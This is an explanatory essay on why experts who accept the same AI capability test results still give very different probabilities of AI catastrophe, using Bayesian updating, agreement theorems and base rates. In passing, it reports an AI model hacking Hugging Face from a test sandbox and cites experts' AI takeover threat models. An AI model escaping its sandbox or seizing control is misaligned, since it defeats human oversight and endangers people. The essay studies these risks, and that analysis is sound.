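# Why shared capability measurements do not produce shared estimates of AI risk

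## From a capability score to a risk estimate

A capability measurement is a test result that shows what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as its score on a set of mathematics problems or the length of the tasks it can complete. A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined harm will happen by a given date, such as a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. Experts in 2026 broadly accept the same test results, yet their risk estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In a 2023 study that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% in the sceptical group.

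### Test results and warnings from late 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing, the model solved two problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to produce a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the model 174 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was a record and higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. They also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

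Results on ordinary office work are lower. Epoch gave several models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to people. The two leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Epoch then tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then topped the Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

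Paul Christiano began a lecture series in Toronto on the evening of the day Fable 5.2 came out. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening, which he called his most important sentence: "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as one individual against the US military. He put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he described the risk of takeover as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year".

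Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, caused a public stir in September by endorsing a colleague's resignation message. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", referring to the chance of AI killing all humans. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the full post.

Sceptics who spoke up in the same months mostly gave no figure. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline, however, refers to recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open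 Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a blogger who takes them seriously. Others object to giving any number. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), by the engineer Jake Gold, argues that the public is wrong to hear "10%" from a senior researcher as an expert estimate, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one.

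### What a capability score leaves out

A good score on a hacking test shows that a system can break into computers when asked to, but it takes separate evidence to find out whether the system tends to do so when nobody wants it to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. Maxwell lists this among the incidents that have deepened concern about AI safety. LeCun told Forlini that such agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". The model's score on a hacking benchmark would be the same whether or not LeCun is right.

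Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. His estimate of more than 10% concerns later systems that might improve themselves until nobody can control them. Since only existing models can be tested, applying their scores to that estimate requires an argument about where scores are heading and what systems at that level would do.

Scores also do not measure who can use a capability. Anthropic says that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability score for the underlying model does not reflect this difference, which matters a good deal when estimating the chance that a criminal gets help with a weapon. GLM 5.3 differs from both because it is an open-weight model, and no company controls how people use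 it after they download it.

Risk also depends on defences. In the Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users to find the holes they were meant to close. The damage this ability can do depends partly on how long users wait for a patch. If browser makers shortened that wait, the risk would fall without any change in the model's score.

Lastly, a benchmark may represent real work poorly. Hong and colleagues give three reasons. Test designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI systems, which makes a high score hard to compare with human performance. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their systems specifically to do well on the test. Epoch built its office tasks to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real work, but they are one organisation's tasks, and a score of 65% on them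 does not measure danger.

Combining many tests into one index also hides uneven performance. When Lee broke down the Epoch index scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable's 167. Someone worried mainly about AI speeding up the writing of AI software would want the software engineering score, which reverses the two models' ranking.

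### What a risk estimate has to specify

The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock realised early on that many expert predictions are too vague to hold the expert to account. He responded by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Public statements about AI often lack an objective measure or a deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several outcomes, from people using AI to build biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control.

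The table compares Hubinger's and Christiano's figures with others circulating that autumn. Buck Shlegeris is an AI safety researcher, and Wennerberg (2026) quotes his post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Scott Alexander, the blogger Pinker addressed, co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". His range appears in Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). The last row comes from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting.

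| Forecaster | Event | Horizon | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | above 10% | Maxwell |
| Christiano, lecture | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | three years | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| Christiano, interview | AI takeover | one year | nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Shlegeris | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | one year | "maybe 20%" | Wennerberg |
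| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% | Axios |
| Alexander | AI extinguishes humanity | none given | 20% to 33% | Pinker |
| AI forecasters | AI kills roughly a billion people | 2030; 2050 | under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |

Many of these estimates are not directly comparable, partly because they cover different periods. Hubinger and Christiano both give a figure of 10%, but Hubinger's covers a decade and Christiano's a single year. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *h*, the probability of the event within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1% a year, a tenth of Christiano's figure, while 10% a year is about 65% over ten years. Neither man claims that the risk is constant, and Christiano expects much of his three-year risk to come after the first year.

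The events differ too. The AI takeover Christiano describes could leave most people alive. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many would die during or soon after a takeover, and he regards the loss of human self-government as terrible even if nobody dies. Turning his figure into a probability of mass death would require multiplying it by a numerical chance of mass death given a takeover, which "reasonably likely" does not provide. Shlegeris's event is broader still because it includes wars set off by AI misalignment. Reading his 20% as a probability of extinction would badly misrepresent his estimate.

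Some forecasts can be compared despite differences in wording. Anything that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than a billion deaths by the same date. The AI forecasters put the probability of a billion deaths from AI by 2050 below 5%. They must therefore put the probability of extinction by AI within the next decade below 5% as well. Hubinger puts it above 10%, a disagreement that differences in definition cannot explain.

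The conditions on a risk estimate are easy to lose or add by accident. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is conditional on nobody slowing AI development, and he hopes the true figure is lower because he hopes governments will intervene. Maxwell's summary adds "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's 10%, but the post itself contains no such condition.

Even a fully specified estimate is a degree of belief about something without precedent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added, as quoted by Harford, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The mathematician Timothy Gowers restricts his discussion to extinction by AI and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He also gives a reason why people still try to estimate the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026),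 he points out that cutting the probability of extinction by just 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

### The steps in between

Getting from a test result to a risk estimate takes several judgements, whether or not the person making them writes them down.

1. **Starting probability.** This is how likely the person thought the harm was before seeing the result. Statisticians call it a prior.
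2. **Reading of the evidence.** The person decides how far the result should move that probability, which depends on how much more they would expect to see it in a world heading for disaster than in a safe one. Christiano made a judgement of this kind in Toronto when he said that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad".
3. **Causal steps to harm.** The person needs some account of how the capability leads to damage, with a probability for each step.
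4. **Final number.** The result is a probability for a defined event by a given date.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI companies, directs his strongest criticism at the causal steps from superintelligence to human extinction. He expects superintelligent machines to arrive eventually but does not believe that machines are trying to take over. Even someone who did believe this, he says, would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He thinks nobody worried about extinction has done so with any sophistication.

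In his interview, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a takeover risk of "significantly more" than 10% if they go full speed ahead. If a takeover this soon would require superintelligence, the takeover risk is one third multiplied by the probability of takeover given superintelligence. That second probability must then be above 30% for the risk to exceed 10%. A critic could accept the one-in-three chance of superintelligence but put the probability of takeover given superintelligence at 1%, which would make the takeover risk about 0.3%.

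That second factor is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event assuming that another has happened. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

Studies of AI risk usually collect forecasts from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, and from domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject regardless of their forecasting record. AI systems are now also a source. Alexander writes that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how their accuracy declines on other kinds, such as conditional questions. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check. Harford calls Tetlock's method of setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory"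 when the prediction is the death of all humans.

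## How different starting probabilities survive the same evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for combining a starting probability, or prior, with new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, write the rule in this form:

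odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Bayes' rule determines how far the evidence should move a person from their starting probability, but not what that starting probability should be. Many people base theirs on a class of past cases, and they choose different classes.

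### A worked update

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 25%, close to the medians of the two groups in the 2023 study. Both accept a new test result and agree that it is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%. The expert's odds rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of 10/13, or about 77%. The gap has grown from 25 percentage points to 76, although neither has misread the evidence.

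Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are a better measure of this gap than percentage points, which are misleading here. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so in base 10 a likelihood ratio of 10 adds exactly 1. The sceptic moves from −3.00 to −2.00 and the expert from −0.48 to 0.52, so they are 2.52 apart before and after. Evidence that both read in the same way does not change that distance, which corresponds to a factor of about 333 in the odds. The sceptic would need evidence with that likelihood ratio to reach the 25% at which the expert began.

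The table continues the example with further results, each of which also has a ratio of 10.

| Results seen | Sceptic | Concerned expert | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 | 2.52 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 | 2.52 |

Enough alarming evidence brings the two estimates close together, but the second result leaves them further apart than the first did. Each result must also add new information. If a second benchmark tests almost the same skill as the first, anyone who has seen the first score could have guessed the second, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

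Reassuring evidence looks different on the percentage scale. A first result with a likelihood ratio of one tenth would lower the sceptic's estimate to 0.01% and the expert's to about 3%. An observer would probably say the two had nearly converged, but their log-odds would still be 2.52 apart.

### How far a coherent person can expect to move

If a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently believe there is a 20% chance that it will later be 1%, because those cases alone would contribute 0.2% to the average, twice the present estimate. The most they can coherently allow is a 10% chance.

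Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, wrote in a 2023 essay that nobody should see more than a 1/*x* chance that their probability will rise *x*-fold. This limit applies to the whole future, not just one date. Suppose the sceptic starts at 0.1% and we freeze their estimate the first time it reaches 1%. Averaged over all possible futures, weighted by their probability, the estimate must still be 0.1%, so the chance of ever reaching 1% is at most one in ten.

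A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and expects next year's tests to change that estimate little is not necessarily being stubborn. Even if the sceptic could learn the whole truth tomorrow, the expected size of the change would be only about 0.2 percentage points, because the estimate has a 0.1% chance of rising 99.9 points and a 99.9% chance of falling 0.1 points. For the expert at 25%, the same calculation gives 37.5 points. The expert can also be much surer of a large fall than the sceptic can be of a large rise. Someone at 25% can coherently be up to 77% sure of dropping to 2.5%, provided that the remaining 23% of cases end in near-certainty of catastrophe.

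Carlsmith uses the rule to challenge sceptics. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave an estimate of one in five million, and Carlsmith points out that someone with that estimate can expect at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. He then imagines such a sceptic seeing GPT-6, which did not yet exist, and starting to feel that the risk is at least 1%. If the sceptic had thought a model that good was more likely than not, its arrival could at most have doubled the estimate. A jump to 1% would mean that the old estimate had never reflected what the sceptic believed about such a model.

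He found a similar fault in his own work. In an earlier report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant AI systems by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome when he saw such systems, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that.

Someone with coherent probabilities can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat on a river has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passenger should think it 80% likely that the sign will be missing and their estimate of the risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks advanced AI is likely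 and probably safe may expect to grow more worried for a while. But the likely rise is small, and would not justify a jump from 8% to 50%.

### When theorems promise agreement

Two well-known theorems appear to imply that reasonable people will end up agreeing. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

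Aumann illustrates his theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and says 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough. The theorem implies that they will keep revising and exchanging their figures until the figures match.

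Two people who know each other's probabilities don't necessarily agree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely states, W, X, Y and Z, and a claim that is true in W and Z. One person can tell only whether the state is one of W and X or one of Y and Z, and so always gives the claim a probability of 1/2. The other can tell only whether the state is Z, and gives the claim a probability of 1 if it is and 1/3 if it isn't. If the state is W, each knows the other's probability and they still differ. The second person cannot rule out Y, and in Y the first person would not know whether the second's probability was 1/3 or 1.

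Experts on AI risk publish their estimates and argue about them in the open, so those estimates may come fairly close to common knowledge. The experts more obviously fail the condition of a common prior. Aumann writes that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when they have "innate" differences in priors. If the sceptic is at 0.1% because of facts the expert has not heard, talking should bring them closer. If the two have already shared every fact and their starting odds still differ by a factor of 333, the theorem does not apply to them.

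The other theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, allows the priors to differ. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out its condition, called absolute continuity. In the version that covers both people, neither may give zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. If both then watch the same stream of data indefinitely, their probabilities for everything still to come in it grow arbitrarily close. The last rows of the table above show a simple case, in which a sceptic who started at 0.1% catches up with the expert.

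The theorem gives no date by which this must happen, which matters when the question is whether a catastrophe will occur by 2036. It also concerns predictions about the data, so two experts could learn to forecast the next benchmark score equally well and still disagree about whether a system with that score is likely to kill anyone.

Over a shorter period, both sides can expect a test to bring their estimates closer and still find that it moves them further apart. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, found that when people have different priors about a claim that is either true or false, each should expect new information to move the other's probability towards their own on average, and both should expect the gap to shrink.

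Suppose a planned test will raise an alarm with a probability of 50% if the world is heading for catastrophe and 5% if it is not, so that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptic puts the chance of an alarm at about 5%, and the expert puts it at about 16%. An alarm would widen the gap between their estimates of catastrophe from 24.9 percentage points to 76. If no alarm comes, the expert's estimate will fall to about 15% and the sceptic's to 0.05%. Averaged over both outcomes, the sceptic expects the gap to shrink to about 18 points, and the expert expects it to shrink to 24.8.

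People's expectations follow this pattern only in part. In experiments reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted how another person's beliefs would respond to evidence. They expected evidence to move the other person only modestly towards the participant's own view, and better evidence made little difference to their predictions.

### Doubt about what a result means

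In the worked update, both people agreed that the test result had a likelihood ratio of 10. Real observers are often unsure what a result means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny doubt about this can make their disagreement permanent.

In their simplest model, two people try to learn whether the world is in state A or state B from an endless public series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. If both know for certain how often *a* appears in each state, they can read the state off the long-run frequency, and their priors stop mattering. Suppose instead that they are slightly unsure. The first person expects *a* to make up almost exactly 70% of signals in state A and 30% in state B, while the second expects 72% and 28%. (These percentages are only for illustration.) Each also allows a very small chance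 that the signals have nothing to do with the state.

If the frequency settles at 70%, the first person concludes that the state is A. The second person expected neither state to produce that frequency, so they decide that the signals are uninformative and return to their prior. When the two people's priors for A are 1/3 and 2/3, their final estimates are at least about a third apart whatever the frequency is. Before the signals begin, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

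Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model that guarantees agreement, some small doubt breaks that agreement in this way. But in one family of cases, agreement breaks down only if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives if it falls off fast, as in a normal distribution. Two people's estimates may also move closer for a long time while the evidence is coarse, then separate as they begin to rely on its finer details.

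In one of their examples, a university president is deciding on a promotion and has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few more papers in it would strengthen the candidate's case, but 2,000 more would make the president doubt the journal. A benchmark score that rises very quickly can raise similar doubts. One observer may conclude that AI has become much more capable, and another that developers have trained their systems on the test. Both may be responding sensibly, and the next high score will not necessarily show which of them is right.

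### One finding, two directions

Jern and colleagues show that the same evidence can rightly move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and becomes less confident.

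The same evidence cannot move two people's estimates in opposite directions if it depends only on the claim in question and they agree on how it depends on that claim. Whatever their priors, they then agree on whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1, which determines whether the evidence raises or lowers their estimates. Their estimates can move in opposite directions when the evidence also depends on something else about which they hold different beliefs, such as who is playing white in a chess game.

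A result about AI can be evidence about two things at once. Suppose that catastrophe requires very powerful AI to arrive soon and human control over it to fail. A new model is far more capable than anyone forecast, and it behaves well throughout many tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. Everyone agrees that its capability should multiply their odds of powerful AI arriving soon by 10, and that its good behaviour should divide their odds of control failing by 5. For simplicity, this example treats the two questions as independent.

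| Person | Powerful AI soon | Control fails if so | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic who doubts that powerful AI is near | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expert who doubts that control will hold | 50% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic who trusts human control | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Expert who strongly doubts control but is less sure of the timing | 30% | 83% | 25% | 41% |

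In the first row, the chance of powerful AI soon rises from 1% to 9% and the chance of control failing drops from 10% to 2%, so the overall risk, which is the product of the two, doubles. For the expert in the second row, the first chance rises from 50% to 91% but the second drops from 50% to 17%, so the overall risk falls. These two people have moved towards each other. The people in the last two rows also began with overall estimates of 0.1% and 25% and accepted the same two ratios for the same finding, but they moved apart. Someone's overall estimate is therefore not enough to predict which way a result should move it.

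Jern and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained, and each group became more certain of its original view. Someone who believes that safe plants have faults and contain them would expect such an event, while someone who believes that a safe plant has no breakdowns would take it as a warning. Jern and colleagues do not claim that the participants reasoned this way, only that the results cannot rule it out.

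To see how often the same evidence moves two people further apart, the researchers randomly chose the probabilities in several simple models, 20,000 times for each set-up. Depending on the set-up, the two simulated people moved further apart in about 5% to 12% of the trials. The researchers also ran an experiment in which 417 people judged which class of disease a patient had, first from a chart of how common each disease was and then after two contradictory test results. In one version, the chart gave participants good reason to dismiss one of the results, so they should have become more certain. When first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group given no such reason. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain.

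### Does lasting disagreement prove that someone is irrational?

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that another person's opinion is usually evidence. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), they write that knowing another person's opinion gives "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Two honest people who know each other's opinions, and who would agree if they had the same information, should therefore not keep disagreeing. On this view, a concerned expert who learns that an equally informed sceptic puts AI risk at 0.1% should treat that figure as evidence.

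This argument has some force for AI risk, because part of the gap may well come from experts having read and worked on different things. But it assumes that people with the same information would agree. That assumption fails for a sceptic and an expert who have different priors, or who are unsure in different ways about what a test measures. John Bullock reached a similar conclusion about voters in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009). He found that learning need not create agreement among people who follow Bayes' rule, and that disagreement between partisans "is never clear evidence of bias".

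Predictable drift in a person's estimate is a better sign of faulty reasoning than disagreement between people. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) points out that under the standard assumptions, a person's present opinion must match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. If a sceptic expects that a year among other sceptics will, on average, lower their estimate, they should lower it now or doubt that the change will be rational. This requirement still applies when people have different background beliefs, as in the chess example. But Dorst thinks the standard assumptions are too strict, and argues that predictable drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous and the right response to it is unclear.

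Large swings can also be a sign of bad reasoning. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a person who follows Bayes' rule must, on average, become more certain in proportion to how much their beliefs move. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For someone who starts at 25%, uncertainty is about 0.19, and total movement should not exceed that on average. A single swing from 25% to 65% adds 0.16, so a group of forecasters who regularly swung up and back with each new model would be overreacting, even if each of them could give a reason every time.

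The people who disagree about AI may still be reasoning badly. Motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to favour a conclusion they want to reach, can produce the same gap as an honest difference in priors. Agranov and Detkova describe a 2024 study by Michael Thaler designed to distinguish the two. It found that people distort new information on subjects such as crime and climate change in favour of what they already believe. Aumann had already reported in 1976 a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant.

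Someone who already doubts a claim may reasonably give less weight to a surprising study that supports it, but Jern and colleagues warn that a person who ignores the study entirely will end up overconfident. They also describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no prior could justify. An observer of AI would make the same mistake by taking a sandbox escape as proof of danger and a year without escapes as proof that the systems are hiding their intentions, or by being reassured by both. Writing down the likelihood ratio for each possible result before the test makes this mistake harder to make, because the ratios for a complete set of outcomes cannot all be above 1.

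## How the choice of base rate sets the starting probability

The sceptic at 0.1% and the concerned expert at 25% may have started from different base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Every event belongs to many such classes, and the base rate differs from one to the next. An AI catastrophe, for example, would be a disaster caused by a new technology, a prophecy of doom that came true, and a case of one kind of intelligence displacing another.

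The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class in 1949. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) summarises his advice as using the narrowest class that has adequate statistics. A car insurer can do this by starting with all drivers in a city and narrowing the class by age and type of car. For AI, the narrowest class would be machines more capable than people. That class has no members yet, so a forecaster has to widen it, and can do so in many ways.

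Anyone estimating a probability from a base rate has to choose a reference class, even if they believe that no single figure is the true one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that belief, on the grounds that people construct probabilities, and therefore dismisses the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that essentially every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), he thought the practical version, about what a person with limited knowledge should do, would always remain.

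### One formula and two answers

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance in every period, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After *n* periods without the event, the chance of no event in the next *m* periods is:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

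AI research is about 70 years old, and 2100 is 74 years away. If the forecaster counts only those 70 years, the chance of no AI catastrophe by 2100 is 71/145, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance of at least one. If the forecaster counts the roughly 300,000 years of human existence instead, the chance of no catastrophe is 300,001/300,075, which leaves about a 0.025% chance of at least one. Both calculations use the same formula and deadline, and both count zero past catastrophes, but the resulting odds differ by a factor of about 4,200, far more than the factor of 333 between the sceptic and the expert.

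Neither figure is a serious estimate. The 51% comes mostly from the rule's built-in assumption. With no data, the rule gives a 98.7% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and 70 years without one lower that only to 51%. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, would reduce the 51% to 30%. The rule also counts the absence of a catastrophe in 1960 as evidence about the risk in 2090, although no computer in 1960 could have threatened humanity. It would give the same 51% for extinction by any other invention of that age.

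The 0.025% estimate has the opposite fault. Almost all of those 300,000 years passed without any AI, so surviving them doesn't show whether people can survive AI. When a catastrophe has never happened, a forecaster can get almost any probability by choosing which years to count.

### What past survival can show

The length of the human record limits how high the natural risk of extinction can plausibly be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed a constant extinction rate *μ*, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*), and asked which rates fit a record of at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so they are almost certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so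 the true risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second bound to 1 in 870,000. Over 74 years, the three bounds come to roughly 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%.

A familiar objection is that survival is no evidence about the risk, because anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. If humanity had died out 100,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count the years. Writers on the subject call such unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow".

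Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that the length of the record is still informative. If the extinction rate had been high, the few populations that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it early, and so would have a short record. They modelled the emergence of scientific observers as a chance event with a constant rate. However low they set that rate, this selection bias raised their upper bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

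The bounds fail only if early observers are almost impossible, for example because science always takes 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The bounds are also consistent with the fossil records of other mammals and early humans, which are less open to this bias. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) rejects the claim that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record at all.

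The survivorship objection therefore barely weakens the bounds. Their main limitation for AI is that they cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk that year more than four times their most cautious bound. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones and warn against dismissing the danger from future technologies, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it seems implausible today.

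### The classes each side uses

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of forecasters who were concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. People take longer to adopt new technology than enthusiasts predict, and old technology often survives alongside it. The sceptics also pointed to earlier alarms that came to little, such as the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and argued that people have kept other dangerous technologies under control.

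One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, said that predicting extinction by 2100 is like predicting both that a car will crash and that the crash will happen between mile markers 1 and 1.1. He found it suspicious that the supposed danger fell within the lifetimes of people now alive.

The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Many less intelligent species died out, including large mammals on most continents, and the group expected humanity to be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than people. One member of the group lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

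Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out humanity, which has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated base rates for many such classes. Some of them appear below.

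| Reference class | Extinction rate |
|---|---|
| Species of large animals after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same losses averaged over the eight species of great ape | 6% |
| The same losses averaged over about 450 species of primate | 0.1% |
| Bird species, for each mammal predator introduced | 0.6% |
| Humanity, for each invention that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6% |
| Humanity over 50 years, from other alleged threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.06% at most |

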